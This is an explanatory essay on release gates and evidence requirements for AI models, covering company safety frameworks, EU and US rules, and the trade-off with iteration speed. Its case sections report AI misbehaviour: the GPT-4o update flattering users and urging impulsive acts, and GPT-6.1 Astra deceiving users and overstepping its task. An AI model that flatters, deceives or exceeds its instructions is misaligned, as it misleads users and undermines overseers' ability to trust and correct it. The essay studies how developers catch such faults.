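# Evidence requirements before AI systems reach users, and their effect on iteration speed

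## What an evidence requirement is and where it sits in the release process

An evidence requirement is a rule that a system may not move to the next stage of release until specified evidence meets a specified standard. At a release gate, someone applies the requirement to the version under consideration, called the candidate, and decides whether to release it, hold it or send it back. Companies that build AI systems set these requirements for themselves, and governments have begun to set them too, because a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day or two and its developers cannot fully predict how it will behave. Meeting the requirements takes time, which reduces a team's iteration speed, or how quickly it can get a change to users and learn from the result. A developer that tests for a month before every update ships fewer updates and finds out later what users think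 of them.

Evidence requirements are older than AI. Under the American drug law of 1906, the government had to prove a label false before it could take a medicine off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, Congress required makers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Aircraft designs were already subject to a similar rule. The Department of Commerce approved the first one on 29 March 1927, two months after the maker applied, according to the government history *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In September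 2023, Anthropic adopted the first AI safety framework, a company policy that ties release to tests for dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

### The five parts of a requirement

A complete evidence requirement specifies what the developer must show, what evidence counts, the standard that evidence must meet, who decides whether it does, and what happens if it doesn't.

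The aircraft rules of 1927 are a good example. The claim was that every plane of one type matched a sound design. As evidence, the maker submitted drawings, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. A factory inspection followed, then flight tests, first with a company pilot and then with a federal inspector. The Secretary of Commerce decided whether to grant a certificate. Without one, the maker had to put every plane through the same analysis and tests. The difficulty was the bar. In October 1927 the department's Aeronautics Branch, short of money and staff, wrote detailed minimum engineering standards into a handbook to make approvals faster. A vague bar is presumably slow because the applicant and examiner have to argue over it each time.

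For example, a requirement for a chat assistant might call for evidence for the claim that the new version does not encourage self-harm. Clinicians grade its answers to 2,000 stored conversations, and the bar is at most two bad answers. The head of safety decides, and a candidate that fails goes back for more training.

It is easy to leave two parts of an evidence requirement vague, namely who makes the decision and what happens if the system fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator decides whether to proceed. The reviewer and the decision-maker are sometimes the same body. A requirement that doesn't say what happens after a failure only commits the developer to running tests. Of the twelve policies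 that METR compared, nine state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

The timing of these choices also matters. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe Spotify's method, in which a decision rule specifies beforehand which decision follows from every possible result. They argue that without such a rule, teams in the same company end up applying different standards, and nobody controls the risk of a wrong decision.

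### One update, from training to general release

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and finishes training a new version on day 0. Engineers start with offline evaluations, which are tests on stored or constructed inputs with no live users involved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. Some of these tests measure what the new version can do that the old one couldn't. Others, called regression evaluations, repeat tasks the old version already handled, so a sound new version should pass nearly all of them. Offline evaluations are fast enough to run on every change, but they give false confidence if the stored inputs don't resemble what users ask.

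On day 3 the candidate reaches the internal gate. After passing it, the candidate enters internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. For a week, employees work with the new version, experts look for odd behaviour, and red teams (people whose job is to attack the system) try to get harmful answers out of it.

The limited-release gate is at day 10. It is the natural place for most safety requirements because it is the last gate before anyone outside the company uses the candidate. The next step is a staged release, which starts with a small group and widens as evidence from that group comes in. Here the company gives the new version to a random 2% of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. This live comparison, called an A/B test, measures what happens with real people, which no offline evaluation can do. But Anthropic says a statistically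 reliable result takes days or weeks, and this test takes two weeks.

The candidate reaches the general-release gate on day 24, and all users have it by day 26. No gates remain after that, so the company can only watch for problems and, if necessary, restore the old version.

The example is invented, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence: offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations that can block a launch, red teaming for the most advanced models, an A/B test with a small number of users, and then the rollout. Some developers also place gates during training, before a candidate is finished.

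### Two burdens of proof

Evidence at a release gate is often inconclusive, so a requirement has to specify in advance whether the system ships when that happens. A proof-of-safety rule holds the system back until evidence shows it is safe, while a proof-of-harm rule lets it ship unless evidence shows it is unsafe.

Until 1962, American drug law came close to requiring the regulator to prove a drug harmful; after that, the company had to prove it safe. Clarke's *50 Years* reports that a company could previously sell a drug 60 days after filing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the agency did not object. Companies did have to submit evidence of safety, but in practice a reviewer had to find any flaw before the deadline. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, kept insisting that the company's data on thalidomide were incomplete and refused to approve the sedative for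 sale in the United States. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in Europe. The 1962 amendments made the outcome depend less on one official's persistence. They gave the FDA 180 days and barred the sale of any new drug without its affirmative decision. Safety cases put the burden of proof in the same place, and Buhl and colleagues start by assuming that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

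A numerical example is the easiest way to see how far the rules diverge. Suppose the invented update reaches the general-release gate with one worrying result. Graders have read 7,200 conversations from each group of the A/B test, one per user, and counted how often the assistant agreed with a false statement by the user. The old version did so in 10.0% of conversations and the new one in 10.4%. With samples of this size, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 0.4 percentage point improvement to a 1.2 point worsening. The company has decided that it can tolerate a worsening of up to 1 point.

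Proof-of-safety corresponds to a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a worsening beyond the tolerated margin. Here the data allow a worsening of up to 1.2, which is more than the margin of 1, so the company holds the update under this rule. Proof-of-harm corresponds to a deterioration test, which checks whether the data show that the new version is worse than the old. They do not, so under this rule the company releases the update.

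| | Proof-of-safety | Proof-of-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with 7,200 conversations per group | Hold | Release |
| Chance of releasing a candidate that is truly 1 point worse | 5% | Over a third |
| Chance of holding a candidate that is truly just as good | Over a third | 5% |
| Decision with 144,000 conversations per group and the same 0.4-point rise | Release | Hold |

The middle rows cover the two possible errors at the smaller sample size. A false release occurs when the company releases a candidate it should have held, and a false hold occurs when it holds one that was good enough to release. The usual 5% error limit in a statistical test caps false releases under proof-of-safety and false holds under proof-of-harm. In each case, the rate of the other error depends on how much data the team collects.

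Under proof-of-safety, a test that is too small delays the team's own release, so the team has a reason to run a larger one. Under proof-of-harm, the same test lets nearly everything through. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* advises users of its testing tool that metrics checked only for deterioration do not affect the sample size they need. The proof-of-harm rule therefore doesn't require a larger test, but the test may be too small to detect harm.

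In the last row, the company has twenty times the data and can be confident that the new version is worse, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The deterioration test blocks the update because the harm is real, but the non-inferiority test lets it pass because the harm is smaller than the margin. Proof-of-safety is therefore the stricter rule when data are scarce, but with plenty of data its strictness depends on the margin. Schultzberg and colleagues explain that Spotify runs both kinds of test on metrics it wants to protect, so that none of them gets worse unnoticed.

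### Evidence of safety and evidence of performance

An evidence requirement can cover a system's safety (the harm it may do), its performance (whether it does its job), or both. The drug laws of 1938 required only evidence of safety, so for 24 years companies could lawfully sell a harmless pill that did not work. Steven Galson, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that many drugs on the market before 1962 did not work for their labelled uses. The 1962 amendments also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies.

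With chat assistants, the greater risk is that developers will accept good performance results in place of safety evidence they haven't gathered. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had done well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

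This was a false release, and the five parts help locate the gap. Nobody had to show anything about sycophancy, so the burden for that risk was proof-of-harm, and the testers' impressions did not amount to proof. Other risks in the same release had a stricter rule. OpenAI could block a launch based on its safety evaluations, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on qualitative signals if necessary, even when the A/B test looks good. That lowers the proof an objector needs, but someone still has to notice the problem and object.

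Flawed performance evidence can also hold back a model that meets the requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. A company that required 60% for release would have held the model back because of faults in the evaluation.

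### How to measure iteration speed

Four measures describe iteration speed: lead time, release frequency, the share of releases that a team must undo, and the time it takes to recover from a bad release. They come from DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams deliver software. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines lead time in ordinary software as the time from when a programmer commits a change to when it is live. For a model, the end of training is the nearest equivalent to the commit. Recovery time covers only failures that a release caused. DORA narrowed the definition in 2023 because the older one also counted events such as data-centre outages, according to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026). In 2024, DORA added a fifth measure, the share of releases that are unplanned repairs.

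The hypothetical update had a lead time of 26 days, 14 of which went to the A/B test. If the candidate had failed the limited-release gate on day 10, spent another week in training and then repeated every stage, the lead time would have been 43 days. In practice, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. The sycophantic version reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so full recovery came roughly four days after the full rollout.

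These measures make false releases easier to detect than false holds. A false release shows up in the share of undone releases and in recovery time. A false hold only lengthens lead time or lowers release frequency, and it can't be distinguished there from a correct hold, which has the same effects.

Harvey reports that speed and stability are not a trade-off, since the teams that do best on one mostly do best on the other. But this is a comparison between teams, so it doesn't show how adding a gate would affect a given team. A team with good automated tests, for example, would do well on both anyway. To improve both, DORA usually advises making each change as small as possible, which model developers can do only in part. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. Each adjustment in its April 2025 update had looked beneficial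 by itself, but the company's early assessment was that combining them may have made the model sycophantic.

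## What AI developers require of themselves before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Under each framework, the company first picks a few capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and defines the level at which each becomes dangerous. It then assesses its models against those levels and explains in writing how it will contain the risk from any model that reaches one.

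The frameworks cover extreme harms. OpenAI's includes only those on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update caused harm far below that threshold, so the framework would not have stopped it. In the same month as that update, OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies.

### What triggers a requirement

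OpenAI applies its framework to any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that its existing safeguards don't cover. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

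Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards, so it requires OpenAI to halt further development until one exists. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

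Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for safety. It also sets "alert thresholds" a little below the dangerous capability levels, because a model might otherwise reach one of those levels between assessments. The April 2026 version of its safety framework added a lower tier of capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

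Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. A new release does not trigger a new report, but if Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so employees may already be using the model when the analysis appears.

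The choice of trigger affects iteration speed. A team that ships five modest updates between two Risk Reports doesn't have to wait for a new report each time. But when an update ships, the latest report may be several months old and may describe somewhat different models.

### What the company has to write down

OpenAI divides the evidence into two documents, one of which, the Capabilities Report, covers what the model can do. Staff run automated tests, using scores set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the wrong hands. If the automated tests are inconclusive, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", such as a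 laboratory study or a trial with human experts.

If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. For a model rated High in biology, the report must list the ways someone could use it to cause severe harm and match each one with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a monitor to spot those it fails to refuse. The report then gives evidence of how well each safeguard works, estimates the remaining risk and states the limits of the evidence. Most releases can reuse safeguards that OpenAI has already tested, so a second report of the same kind should usually be much quicker to write than the first.

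Google DeepMind asks for a similar assessment of the remaining risk, and also for a safety case when a model reaches one of the higher levels. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover the threats, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an example of such an argument. The first threat it covers is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The case rests on eight claims, some with several supporting claims. One of the eight is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere. Its support includes two narrower claims, about Anthropic's training methods, that such misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely". This structure usefully shows readers where the argument is weak, but no calculation derives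 the larger claim from the smaller ones.

The standard for safeguards is similarly loose at all three companies. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, but chooses that target for each deployment. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic, in its recommendations for the industry, calls for a "strong argument". None of the three gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe for a release.

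### Who decides, and who can overrule them

With a bar this loose, the outcome depends heavily on who applies it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Internal experts and other staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same unnamed function |
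| Who stands above them | The board, which can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can review it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Not specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise on a release but cannot block it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may reject its recommendations. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". This keeps a slow review from holding up a release indefinitely. It also lets a chief executive who wants to ship accept a risk that every reviewer thinks is too high, unless the board steps in.

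Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and its chief executive decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and release. They then share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to appoint directors. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. This disclosure is a weaker check than a veto, but it makes it harder for the two decision-makers to overstate the case for safety unnoticed.

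Google DeepMind discloses the least. A researcher at the think tank GovAI, writing in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new lower tier and the tighter security but found the governance section thin. Google DeepMind does not say who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The company may well have clear internal rules on these points, but outsiders cannot check whether it followed them.

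### Why Anthropic moved from thresholds to reports

Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closest to a complete evidence requirement, and it specified what would happen after a failure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

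Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds, because they could miss new risks or trigger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Anthropic also allowed six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, between full assessments, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

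The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest conditions are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful developer pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic had also found that a fixed list of protections for future models was "overly rigid", since nobody knew which would work.

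Thresholds had also become hard to test. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

The objection is that this leaves the bar undefined. Outsiders can see whether a company kept a promise to pause when a model passes a given test, but a company can hardly break a promise to make a strong argument, because the people who judge the argument also run the company and profit from the release. Critics had already made this complaint about the 2024 version. Anthropic concedes part of it, writing that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Its preferred remedy is for third parties to judge the arguments of every leading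 developer.

In the policy's defence, the old thresholds were less firm than they looked, since Anthropic could decide that a test it had triggered was too conservative. The public also learns more from the reports than it would from a simple pass. Anthropic has to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rival models, and it has to review some of its earlier decisions. I think the change constrains Anthropic less and informs the public more, and whether that is a good trade depends on whether anyone outside the company can act on the information.

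The threshold for automated AI research was an early test of the new approach. Roughly, a company crosses it when AI does enough of the research to double the earlier pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

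Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, according to a system card dated the day before. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

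Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to get an outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report, but it does not automatically stop anything. It also triggers two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and have weak safety measures.

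Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy explicitly allows Anthropic to take such a step even where no rule requires it. The pause is good evidence that a company can hold back without a fixed threshold, but we can infer little from it about whether Amodei under more pressure, or a successor, would do the same.

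### When a rival releases first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

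The case for the clause is that safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Strict rules would then mostly slow down OpenAI's releases and inconvenience its legitimate users, some of whom might switch to the less protected product. The clause also requires the company to announce that it is lowering its standard, which is better than lowering it quietly.

The strength of this argument depends on whether attackers can switch models. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon, and a rival model has no safeguards. If all 100 can use the rival model, OpenAI's safeguards make no difference. But if only 40 can, perhaps because the rival model needs expensive hardware, the other 60 have only OpenAI's. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of those 60, 3 get through, and 43 people in total get dangerous help. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to stop only 60%,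 24 get through and the total rises to 64.

The relaxed safeguards in this example are still far more protective than the rival's, so they easily meet that condition. The only remaining obstacle is the condition about overall risk, which requires OpenAI to estimate how many attackers could use each model. I doubt anyone can do this well, and a company losing customers to a rival has a reason to guess low.

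The clause could also lead developers to weaken their safeguards one after another. Once OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards, a third company with a similar rule can cite both competitors to justify relaxing its own. A single reckless developer could lower the standard for all of them, since each of the others can truthfully claim to be better than the worst. OpenAI says it included the "more protective" condition to avoid such a race to the bottom, but the condition only requires OpenAI to stay above the worst performer.

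OpenAI also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI has no duty to announce that this made a difference. Google DeepMind likewise notes that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few protections, and it attaches none of OpenAI's three conditions. Anthropic has the most demanding procedure. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must publish an analysis of the competition and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

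### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than previous models and more likely to overstep its task to complete it. OpenAI had already paused development of other models over similar concerns.

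The two faults are worse together. If a model oversteps its instructions but reports honestly what it did, the user has a chance to undo the damage, which they might not know about if the model also deceived them.

These faults are not capability thresholds. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI might claim as part of its case for its safeguards that the model's own values will keep it from causing severe harm, and deception counts as evidence against that claim. But OpenAI already had tests for both faults. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on whether the previous model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users about its coding work. Staff could therefore compare the candidate with a model that had passed, which is presumably easier than deciding from scratch how much deception to allow.

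OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. Seventeen months later, it measured a planned release's faults in advance and cancelled the release because of the results. This change is encouraging, and it is roughly what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode.

It is harder to establish whether the decision was correct. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow failure but doesn't specify where the bar was or how far short the model fell. The decision could in principle have been a false hold, although more deception than in earlier models is a good reason for caution. Users did not wait long for an alternative, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

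Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. The framework supports his worry, because OpenAI's leadership could also have accepted the risk and released the model, and the Safety Advisory Group could not have stopped them. An outside decision-maker would reduce this dependence on one company's restraint, but it would have to decide about as fast as OpenAI did, or each release would take longer even when the model is fine.

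### When the evidence is late or incomplete

A company can also follow its procedure and decide on poor evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported several lapses. It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale.

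Anthropic concluded that all of these posed minimal risk. The late evaluations seem the least serious, since the team used the extra days to improve its tests. Leaving out standard techniques is more worrying, because it makes a model look less capable than it is, so the developer is more likely to release a model that it should have held back. Weak testing is also harder to spot than a missed deadline, because the report looks normal and the score is reassuring.

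The company responded by extending the deadline to six months and tracking gaps in its testing. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. These corrections are sensible, but every rule that changed became easier to meet.

Publishing findings is a separate obligation. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, so users and researchers can check them from the first day. The promise covers only frontier models, and OpenAI decides which models those are. Google DeepMind's framework contains no comparable promise to the public. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not contained.

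## What laws and governments require before release

A company that breaks its own safety policy answers mainly to its own board. If it breaks a law, an outside authority can fine it or order its product off the market, but most current AI laws still let the developer decide whether its evidence is good enough. Of the five regimes in the table, only the FDA's review of medical devices explicitly makes a release wait for an official's decision.

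| Regime | Trigger | Evidence | Who judges it | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed field, such as hiring, or in a regulated product | Technical file showing that the system meets the Act's requirements | Usually the provider; an independent body for most products | No fixed review period; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Model report explaining why the risk is acceptable | The provider; the EU's AI Office receives the report | Due by release, with up to 15 working days' grace |
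| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ training operations | Public transparency report | The developer; the state can sue later | Due by release |
| FDA device review | Medical purpose | Comparison with a device already on sale, or proof of safety and effectiveness | The FDA | About 90 days on the commonest route, plus pauses |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Score on a classified test of hacking ability | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to outside partners |

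### Rules that depend on what the system is for

A CV-screening tool sold in the EU is a high-risk system, however simple the software. National Law Review also lists education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because a manager could paste CVs into it.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. The provider checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, then compiles a technical file and signs a declaration that the system complies. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself, and no official reads the file before the system is sold. An independent organisation takes part in the assessment for most AI in regulated products, such as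 medical devices, and for some biometric systems. The provider must repeat the process after a substantial modification.

Companies don't have to do any of this yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026). The law firm Cobalt says the rules were delayed because the technical standards, the assessment system and the official guidance were still unfinished.

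The standards matter because the Act's requirements are vague. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a provider has to guess what that means for a CV-screening tool. Once the EU publishes a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform. American aircraft regulators solved a similar problem in 1927 with their handbook of minimum engineering standards. The EU set its deadline before the standards were written and did not finish them in time.

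The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market at the start date until their design changes significantly. This saves companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to release before that date and then avoid significant design changes.

The FDA judges the evidence itself. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and, if its technology differs, be as safe and effective. For software that spots strokes on brain scans, the evidence might be a test on stored scans that doctors have already diagnosed. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, but the count pauses when it asks for more information, and the maker has up to 180 days to answer.

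New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk go through a different review, which the FDA aims to finish in 150 days. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials, and the law gives the FDA 180 days for that review. Makers can also get planned changes approved in advance.

An earlier product gives reviewers a much clearer standard for comparison than "appropriate" accuracy does. OpenAI had the same advantage when it could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with earlier models. But small losses can add up. If reviewers accept a device that is 1 percentage point less accurate than the one before, and the next maker compares its device with that one, five such rounds could lower accuracy by 5 points without anyone having approved a drop that large.

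### Rules that depend on the size of the model

For general-purpose models, the EU and California instead base their requirements on the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The amount of computing is a crude proxy for danger, but developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, so the duties don't come as a surprise just before release.

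The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs it sends a report on each covered model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In the report, the developer describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version first and the full report within 15 working days. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report, at or before release, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and explaining what part outside evaluators played.

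Neither regime includes a review period, so a company can release a model the same day it finishes its tests and report. After release, the Commission can evaluate the model, fine the developer or order the model off the market, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers with the heaviest duties.

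OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules, and it illustrates the evidence they produce. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The law seems to have made OpenAI cover the subject again, without yet producing much evidence about it before release.

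OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new level of danger because it could not rule that out. In those cases, it required proof of safety before giving the model a lower classification. When deciding whether to release a model, the company asks whether the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", which it defines itself.

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking the framework it has published, which makes such frameworks harder to ignore. This partly addresses the complaint that voluntary policies bind nobody. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish and explain the change.

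### The American arrangement of 2026

No federal law requires AI developers to prove that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary scheme for the risk of cyberattacks. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

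The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners have it before public release. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order establishes who classifies a model, but not what the developer has to show, how strong the evidence must be or what happens if the agencies find a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory.

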